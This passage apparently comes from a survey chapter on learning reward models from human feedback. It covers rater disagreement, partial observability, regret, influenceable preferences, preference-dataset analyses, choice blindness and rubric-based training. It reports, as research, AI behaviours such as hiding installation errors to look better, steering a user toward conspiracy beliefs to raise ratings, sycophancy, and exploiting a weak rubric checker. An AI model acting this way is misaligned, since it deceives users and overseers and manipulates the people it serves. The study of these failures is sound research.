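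Another remedy is to record that raters disagree. Distributional preference learning replaces each single score with a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The method had no labels showing which standard each rater had applied. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. One version of the new method did so for 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores, but for 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. The second comparison predicted helpfulness verdicts with 66.2% accuracy, against 68.2% for the standard model. The study tested reward models, not assistants trained on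 them.

Other work studies how much average benefit people lose in the worst case through this sort of aggregation. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win predicted comparisons without first reducing preferences to a single score, has the best possible guarantee. Its results for standard RLHF are more negative. The paper leaves open whether a little extra information could improve on that guarantee, and notes that a high average may still be unfair to some people.

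### What raters cannot see

A rater judging advice about ibuprofen can't check the condition of the patient's kidneys, and a user whose assistant searches the web doesn't see most of what it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. It assumes that a rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then chooses between outputs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value she expects under that belief. Standard training on unlimited data from such raters recovers how good each output looks to them.

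How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the amount by which they underestimate it. If the policy that looks best looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, meaning that the policy sacrifices real value to look better. They prove that at least one must occur if what happened fully determines what raters see. Neither requires an intention to mislead, since training that reinforces whatever looks good is enough.

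In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can leave the log empty. Using invented values, suppose a failure that the user can see is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −8 because nobody will fix it, and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 30%, she values the empty log at −2.4, so hiding the error scores better than showing it. The assistant has an incentive to hide errors as long as she puts that chance below 62.5%.

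Distrust also causes problems. In Lang and colleagues' other example, a successful installation prints nothing by default, and a distrustful rater takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant did nothing. Training then favours a long, detailed log that proves the work was done, even though the user would rather not read it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an adviser on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

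If developers knew what raters believed on seeing each log, they could correct for it, though not always completely. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Developers can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases from raters' choices, and a reward function that gives suppressed errors an enormous value can fit the data as well as the correct one. The second example has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, using four sets of beliefs in total. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of the four, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that the data would not determine the answer.

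They also prove that small errors in modeling raters' beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned reward, as long as knowing those beliefs exactly would have been enough to determine the reward. In practice, the beliefs are hard to find out, since they vary from person to person and nobody forms a complete picture of a complex system. Developers might do better to show some raters everything, at greater expense, and combine their judgments with cheaper ones from raters who see less.

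### Small errors and bad policies

Even when raters are well informed and agree, a reward model trained on limited data will make some mistakes. Developers usually check how often it predicts raters' choices correctly, but their goal is a good policy, and Lambert calls this an objective mismatch. The standard measure of a policy's shortfall is regret, the gap between its true reward and that of the best available policy. A reward model can have a tiny average error and still produce a policy with high regret, because the error is averaged over answers like those in the data, while training steers the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, including answers unlike those in the data.

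Suppose the starting model gives a trick answer worth 0 points once in 1,000 responses, and an ordinary answer worth 1 point the rest of the time. The reward model scores ordinary answers correctly but gives the trick answer 11 points. Its average error on the starting model's answers is 0.011 points, and only about one random pair of answers in 500 contains the trick answer. A policy that only maximises the reward model's score gives the trick answer every time, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the largest possible here.

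Limiting optimization reduces exploitation of reward errors. Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy in this example gives the trick answer 96% of the time with β at 1, 13% with β at 2, and 0.7% with β at 5. The penalty also suppresses real improvements. With β at 5, a good answer that is one point better than an equally common alternative rises only from 50% to 55%. Best-of-n sampling can't make any answer more than n times as probable as before, so it can't multiply the average error by more than n. Best-of-16 returns the trick answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Exploiting reward errors in this way can produce the overoptimization that researchers have measured in training.

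A stronger guarantee requires a limit on the largest error. If no answer's score were off by more than 0.1, the policy with the highest learned reward would have a regret of at most 0.2, since at worst the best answer scores 0.1 too low and the answer the policy chooses scores 0.1 too high. Testing on ordinary answers can't establish such a limit, because an answer that almost never appears in the test could have any score.

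Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. Training speed depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure because it depends only on their order. If a good answer scores 0.001 more than a bad one, the ranking is correct but the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy is still desirable, according to the paper, because an accurate reward model is usually harder to exploit.

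Developers can also treat the learned reward as uncertain and train the policy to do reasonably well under a range of plausible alternatives. Standard robust optimization judges each policy by its worst result across those alternatives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each alternative. In the example above, suppose the trick answer might be worth either 0 or 11 points. Standard robust optimization would avoid it. Minimising the largest regret would mean giving it about 91% of the time, because missing a possible gain of 10 points outweighs losing 1. Either method would work better if the developer could rule out the 11, but the preference data lack the information needed to do so.

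### When training can change the rater

The results so far assume that raters' preferences stay the same whatever the assistant does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, how a person evaluates outcomes is part of the situation the AI system acts in, and the system's actions can change it.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He first rates this −100, but rates it +100 once the system has made him a conspiracy theorist. Suppose that doing nothing counts as zero. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than doing nothing. If it maximises only his final evaluation, converting him scores better even with a single step, because the converted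 Bob makes that evaluation and his earlier objection isn't counted.

Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF for language models similar to this second objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have won them over through flattery, an air of authority or omissions. Training on approval a month later would give an assistant more time to change the user. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised, or asking users for hindsight feedback would therefore reward both answers that turn out well and answers that lead people to think they did. The strength of the incentive to change users depends on how much an assistant can do so and whether the changes affect the feedback.

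The paper proves that the incentive is quite general for systems that maximise people's evaluations at the time. It assumes that a person can have two ways of evaluating things and that the system can permanently switch them from the first to the second. If the average reward per step after the switch is higher than anything achievable without it, the best policy over a long enough period is to cause the switch. Causing it may reduce reward at first, but that loss occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Shortening the period doesn't reliably help. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

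Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. The table applies the objectives to Bob, assuming he starts without the conspiracy beliefs.

| What the system maximises | Best policy toward Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His evaluations at each moment | Convert him, given more than two steps | Changing people can pay off |
| His evaluation at the end | Convert him, even in one step | Ignores his earlier objections |
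| His evaluation at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in whatever views he starts with |
| His evaluation of the next step only | Leave him alone | Misses later harm and limits planning |
| The evaluations he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping him improve his views |
| His evaluations at each moment, without altering how they develop | Leave him alone | Can rule out almost any useful action |
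| One evaluation that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone has to justify the selection |
| An improvement on doing nothing by every evaluation he could come to have | Leave him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Sticking to a person's initial evaluation can go badly wrong, even though it looks like the safest choice for Bob. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but hates it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

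The mathematics can't determine which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story behind the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the −100 could come from a child who hates piano lessons and the +100 from the adult who is glad of them. The last objective in the table can be applied without deciding which changes are legitimate. It allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, both by the person's present standards and by any others they might come to hold. A tutor who makes a subject clearer could pass this test, since the student need not object either before or after understanding it. To apply the test to an assistant, though, a developer would need to know how users would judge the outcome by standards they don't yet hold, and preference data contain only judgments users have already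 made.

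## What preference datasets show raters reward

Preference data rarely include raters' reasons, but analysts can look for properties that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Any such property may be a reason for the raters' choices.

### From choices to candidate grounds

Analysts usually fit the same kind of regression as in the earlier example with weights for accuracy and length. For each pair of responses, they measure the difference in each property, such as word count, and find the weights that best predict which response raters chose. Including several properties at once lets them estimate the effect of each while holding the others fixed.

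A program can count words and headings, and a language model can judge vaguer qualities such as politeness, but both measure only the properties the analyst chose. Newer methods also propose the properties. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to read pairs of responses and suggest principles that might explain the raters' choices. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal representation of a text into separate features.

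Their method turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this difference from a set of 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate with its strength. Finally, they regress the verdicts on the remaining features and the difference in word count. They tested the top ten features from each of five datasets, and 43 of the 50 helped predict verdicts, compared with 28 of 50 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which tended to find broader principles.

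A property that predicts raters' choices may not be the reason for them. In Community Alignment, one of the datasets Movva and colleagues studied, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators probably rejected such responses because they missed the point. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the losing response told them to rent or buy second-hand. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Researchers could test the first explanation by showing people the same fashion advice with and without the remark about renting, then doing the same for a question where sustainability matters.

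Some evidence suggests that the features are related to what annotators cared about. Some annotators had written explanations of their choices, which the autoencoder was not given. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of responses, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause people's choices. A reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn to penalize sustainability even in an answer about climate policy. The regression may therefore be a better guide to what a reward model could learn from the data than to why people made their choices.

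### Agreement with the user

An early analysis of this kind looked for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 properties, including truthfulness, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's beliefs and biases. A regression on these labels correctly predicted which response raters preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same kind of data.

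Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but the effect was modest. No single property changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal. Truthfulness also helped. A response that corrects a mistaken user therefore gains from being truthful but loses from disagreeing, and a reward model trained on these preferences may learn to favour both truthfulness and agreement.

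The raters in HH-RLHF held the conversations themselves, so a response that matched the user's views also matched the rater's. Flattery is therefore a plausible reason for their preferences. But users are often right, and GPT-4 will have missed some factual errors when it judged truthfulness. Agreement with the user could then predict raters' choices partly because responses that agreed were also more accurate in ways the labels didn't capture.

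Later data also show that the appeal of agreeable answers depends on who is judging. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment annotators had a 12-point preference for optimistic responses that left out criticism. In another dataset, which uses Reddit upvotes as preference labels, users preferred responses that were critical and stressed the harms.

### Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena

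Chatbot Arena is a public website where people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A Bradley-Terry regression on the votes scores and ranks the models. In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, came surprisingly close to the top. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes this to the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusing too many requests.

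LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, measured the effect of style. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four properties to the regression: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each enters as the difference between the two responses' values divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when added to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. LMSYS then put the results on a common scale. With style in the regression, a model's score should reflect how well it does against rivals whose answers look similar.

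| Property | Weight with all four properties included | Weight with length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.056 |

A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer on this scale would beat an equally strong rival about 56% of the time. For lists, the figure is just under 51%. The weight on lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists. The weight on length could shrink in the same way if LMSYS added to the regression another property that longer answers tend to have.

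With all four properties controlled, a version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first, but the rankings below it changed considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS did not control for refusals, so any votes Claude lost by refusing still counted against it.

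LMArena's April 2025 follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds each response's emoji count and its tone, as classified by a Gemini model. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. Very positive responses had a slight advantage, with a weight of 0.029 against −0.026 for neutral ones, and emojis made almost no difference. In the raw votes, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

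Very negative responses also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena's examples of each tone suggest a possible reason. The very negative one correctly tells a user that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. The mildly negative one corrects a user's wording and then gets a simple puzzle wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Voters may have been responding to accuracy rather than the tone the regression measured, but two examples can't establish a pattern.

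### The same property in different datasets

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets. They tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their results are therefore mostly about advice, opinions and conversation, and don't show how much raters reward accuracy.

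Raters can reveal a preference only about properties that differ between the responses they see. Annotators for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's developers drew responses from 21 language models, which differ in tone and in whether they answer the question. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four responses reflecting diverse values, which differ more in content, for example by recommending luxury or budget travel. A developer who wants to know whether people prefer secular or traditional advice needs pairs with one of each.

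Raters in different datasets often disagree about the same property. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but count against it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters like an informal, expressive tone, while PRISM annotators dislike it more than any other property in the comparison. Developers commonly combine preference datasets, and a standard reward model's input doesn't include which dataset a pair came from. The source is then hidden context in the sense of Siththaranjan and colleagues, and conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unplanned ways.

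These features also explain more of raters' preferences in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict raters' choices using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On Chatbot Arena, the features achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset has no readable description yet.

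Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried to better predict which responses raters chose in HH-RLHF by giving ten language models four extra measurements of each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close it was in meaning to the prompt. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and it picked the winning response 83% of the time, up from 72%. Toxicity helped most on its own, raising the AUC to 0.80, while length raised it to 0.77. Yet chosen and rejected responses hardly differed on any of these measurements. Chosen responses were about three words longer on average. Toxic responses lost more often, but most chosen and rejected responses had almost no toxicity. Oprea and Bâra conclude that properties with little effect individually can matter in combination.

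That is plausible, since a refusal can be right for one request and irritating for another. But the size of the improvement is surprising, because all four measurements come from text already available to the models. Movva and colleagues' reward model reached an AUC of 0.79 from text alone on a filtered version of the same dataset, so some of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. Oprea and Bâra also classify 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses as refusals. That is implausibly high for a dataset with so many ordinary requests for help, and it casts doubt on their finding that refusals have little effect on preference.

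### Is the preference for length a bias?

Raters may prefer longer answers because length looks impressive, or because longer answers tend to cover more of what raters need. Developers would want a reward model to ignore length itself but still reward coverage. LMSYS acknowledges that the Arena weight on length is compatible with either explanation. An answer to a reasoning problem that shows its working is longer and may also be better. In that case, controlling for length removes credit that the model earned by being thorough.

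After Movva and colleagues controlled for word count, PRISM annotators were still 44 points more likely to choose an informative answer over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. On Reddit, concise and direct advice gained 31 points. These results suggest that raters respond to substance and don't always prefer longer answers.

Other results suggest that appearance matters too. Headings, lists and bold type gained 19 points on Chatbot Arena with length held constant. This formatting adds no information, but it can make the information easier to use. One Community Alignment annotator said a list made a cycling route easier to follow.

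Wu and Aji come closer to a direct test in *Style Over Substance*. They had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Marking down a short answer isn't necessarily a bias, since it may have left out something useful. But the judges either missed the factual errors or thought them less serious than brevity, and either way a reward model trained on such verdicts would learn to favour a full answer over a correct one.

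Indirect evidence also suggests that length has some value. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The experiment did not test what raters like, but it shows that discouraging length can remove more than padding.

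An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying bulk and content independently. For example, raters could compare a correct two-sentence diagnosis that hot water killed the yeast in a loaf with two longer versions of equal length. One would repeat the diagnosis in different words, and the other would add the right water temperature. Raters would be rewarding bulk if they preferred the repetitive version to the original, and completeness if they preferred only the version with the temperature. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length. Until there are more such results, the most reasonable view is that both explanations are partly right. Bulk probably matters most when raters can't easily check the content.

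### How these preferences compare with developers' aims

Whether a rewarded property is a problem depends on what the developer wants. The table compares some of Movva and colleagues' results with aims that most developers of general assistants probably share. The changes are in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Property of the response | Dataset | Change in chance of winning | Fit with common aims |
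|---|---|---|---|
| Gives concrete, practical suggestions | Community Alignment | +36 | Matches |
| Fulfils a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34 | Matches |
| Engages with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 | Matches |
| Refuses the user's request | Chatbot Arena | −31 | Conflicts when the request is harmful |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 | Conflicts when the uncertainty is warranted |
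| Uses prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 | Mostly taste |

The clearest conflict is over refusals on Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate, often of requests for sexual or violent material, and that voters almost always chose the response that complied. These voters probably knew what they wanted, so a reward model that learned to penalize such refusals would have captured their reasons correctly but would still be unsafe. On a safety test where guessing scores 25%, a reward model trained on the Arena votes scored 8.9%. After the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. The same correction raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Arena rating by 112 points, which supports the earlier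 suspicion that it had lost votes because of its refusals.

Uncertainty is harder to classify because the feature covers both honest doubt and evasion. HH-RLHF raters may have been right to reject responses that dodged an easy question, but a reward model could learn to penalise every admission of doubt. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on this dataset made models overconfident. InstructGPT's developers, by contrast, suspected that rewarding humility had taught their model to hedge. The data can alert a developer to either risk, but someone has to read the pairs to find out how often the uncertainty was justified.

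Individual raters disagree about matters of taste. The Community Alignment dataset records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varied from person to person. The choice between prose and lists varied most. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, and the preference differed by age, gender and education. The same kind of estimate implies that about 96% of annotators favoured concrete, practical suggestions. A developer can safely let users choose between paragraphs and lists. Attitudes to sustainability also varied, partly along political lines, and Movva and colleagues advise more caution about personalising such features, because an assistant that adapts to its users' politics could leave them in an echo chamber.

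## What raters give as their reasons, and criteria written in advance

Analysts who work from verdicts alone have to infer raters' reasons from what the winning answers have in common. Asking the raters is simpler. Developers can also write down beforehand what a good answer should contain and score outputs against those criteria.

### Written justifications

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with written reasons. Nvidia paid for three to five annotators to judge each pair of responses. The annotators rated both responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, graded their preference between the two on a six-point scale, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie. The researchers then dropped pairs on which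 the annotators disagreed widely or showed no overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

Reasons like these can record much more than a verdict does. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The expert preferred response B because response A used hashtags, broke the length limit and never named the product. The expert also noted that B left out the "in advance" idea, a flaw in the preferred response that a verdict alone would not have recorded.

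Nvidia's researchers tested whether such reasons improve a reward model. They trained a Llama model to write a justification and then name the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models pick the better of two responses. The same model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%. Their best reward model scored 94.1%. It learned from the helpfulness ratings and from how strongly raters preferred one response to the other, without any written reasons.

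The researchers suggest that a model may infer why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. But most of the loss came from maths and code, where the score fell from 90.9% to 84.9%. On difficult conversational pairs, which are closest to what the annotators judged, the justifications raised the score slightly, from 80.0% to 82.2%. The researchers also caution that their dataset was small and its justifications free-form. Since RewardBench checks only verdicts, a model could learn the annotators' reasons perfectly without scoring any higher.

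### Do people know why they chose?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report what caused their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiments. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

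In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, and many still argued for the opposite of their original answers.

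Wu tried the same trick on people doing the work of RLHF raters. Fifty participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a new page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected. Language models then sorted the explanations, with some manual checking.

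| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the rejected response on the page | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Participants therefore did not object to 91% of the swaps, but that figure overstates how often they defended a choice they had not made. Only the third group clearly did so. Those in the second group seem to have written from memory, and their reasons were at least about the response they had chosen. A developer would learn nothing from the vague remarks, such as "Good response. I like it", even without a swap. A more serious problem is that justifications written after an unnoticed swap matched genuine ones in length and timing, so simple quality checks would not detect them.

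Swaps were also easy to miss because the page showed only one response and many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's original verdicts only 56% of the time. Wu treats unnoticed swaps as a kind of corruption in the training data. But nobody swaps responses in ordinary labelling, so 91% is not an estimate of how many recorded verdicts are wrong.

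### Reasons a person would stand by

A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. Suppose the rater in the ibuprofen example chose the long, confident answer for its tone, but wrote that she chose it for its accuracy. If a researcher proved this to her, she would probably say that accuracy should have decided it. Her stated reason is then a good guide to the standard she wants the assistant to meet, even though it doesn't explain her choice. If her choice conflicts with that standard, a developer might do better to train on the standard.

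This works for general standards, but less well for claims that a particular answer meets them. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that explained Lucifer's link with the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate". Accuracy is a sensible standard, but someone other than the rater has to check whether the answer meets it.

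People may also come to endorse a reason because they have just given it. Wu cites follow-up studies in which experimenters swapped people's choices of faces or reversed their answers about politics. The swaps carried over into people's later choices, and the reversals shifted how they intended to vote. Asking a rater for reasons could change her standards in the same way. Her endorsement of a reason would count for more if she still held to it after learning what had actually influenced her judgment.

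### Reward models that write out their reasoning

An ordinary reward model outputs a number without an explanation. Newer generative reward models are language models that write a critique of both responses before naming the better one. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matches the human one. But a guess between two responses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with it.

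Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach the human verdict with a flawed critique. They counted a critique as flawed if it shared too few of its main points with the human's, so a sound critique that made different points would also count. When the models reached the human verdict, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one small reward model. Such mismatches were very rare on maths problems, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In one example, a model and a human critic preferred the same account of the French Revolution. The model chose it for its structure and called both accounts factually correct, while the human had rejected the other account for its historical errors.

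Wang, Liu and colleagues built a finer measure called rationale consistency, which is the average share of the experts' reasons that a model also gives. They used GPT-5 to break each expert's justification into separate reasons, usually after discarding generic praise. The model under test lists five reasons, and a language model matches the two lists one to one, so that a single broad remark can't count as several reasons.

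For the advertisements, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose response B, as the expert had. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths and gave three of the expert's four reasons. The smaller one praised B's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and gave none of the expert's reasons. The best of the 19 models tested scored about 0.4 overall. It is hard to tell whether that is low without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give.

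Training on verdicts alone made the match worse. In one comparison, it fell from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3 and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the model's reasons that praised one response but failed to compare it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% afterwards.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then also rewarded models for matching the human reasons, with more credit for listing those first. At each matching reason, they calculate the share of the reasons listed up to that point that match, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If the expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the two matches came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A wrong verdict reduces the reward to zero. With this reward, the match on HelpSteer3 rose to 37%, though on creative writing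 it reached only 25%. Verdicts also improved, with the larger of two models going from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

Nvidia's researchers had found that training a model on annotators' reasons made its verdicts slightly worse. The results may differ because they trained their model to imitate the annotators' wording, whereas the later method rewards a model for making the same points in any words. Wang, Wang and colleagues also got better verdicts by rewarding agreement with human critiques. To reduce the annotation needed, they trained another model to predict that agreement for pairs without a human critique.

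Even a perfect match would show only that a model writes the same reasons people write. People's stated reasons may not have caused their verdicts, and the model's critique may also be a rationalisation, so researchers also run counterfactual tests of explanations. Wu found signs of rationalisation in AI judges. He had fifteen language models choose between responses, then calmly told each that it had preferred the other one. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their original reasons were still in the conversation. But when DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, without reasons, the share of false attributions it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model pretending to share its developers' aims. Their results don't require any pretence, since a model could produce them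 by relying on superficial cues that predict the verdict.

### Criteria written in advance

A developer can avoid the problem of self-report by deciding in advance what should count. Constitutional AI does this with one fixed set of general principles. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric-based training back to Constitutional AI. Rubric-based training uses a separate list of criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is a weighted total. The list is not meant to describe what caused a rater's choice, so choice blindness is no objection to it. Anyone can also read the criteria and dispute them.

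Here is an invented rubric for grading answers to the man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with lisinopril. The short answer is correct but leaves out one fact. The long answer covers everything but also tells him to double his lisinopril to compensate, which is dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect | 6 | No | Yes |
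| Says the combination can strain the kidneys | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests an alternative such as paracetamol | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives unsafe advice | −2 | No | Yes |

In the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, a response's score is the total absolute weight of the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria. The short answer gets 6 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The long one gets 18 out of 20, or 0.90, so training would favour it. The short answer would score higher only if the penalty for unsafe advice were more than 6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, which let a response make up for missing something critical by meeting easier criteria. One remedy is to treat several criteria as a single item that counts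 only if the response satisfies all of them.

A general list of criteria can miss what one person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets an individual user's criteria with one that avoids them. Human annotators found both kinds good in general, though they rated the second kind somewhat less helpful. No reward model tested picked the response that met the user's criteria more than 75.94% of the time. Most of the tests gave the models no information about the user, so they could not have known the criteria. The result is therefore better evidence of the limits of a single score for everybody than of faulty learning.

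### Why the answers grew longer

Rubric-based training raises models' scores on tests they weren't trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.21 to 0.32 when a strong language model checked its answers against the rubrics during training. With a weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at 0.29 and then slipped.

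The weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, made mistakes that the policy learned to exploit. Early in training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. With the strong checker, the panel rejected 15–21% and the rate showed no upward trend.

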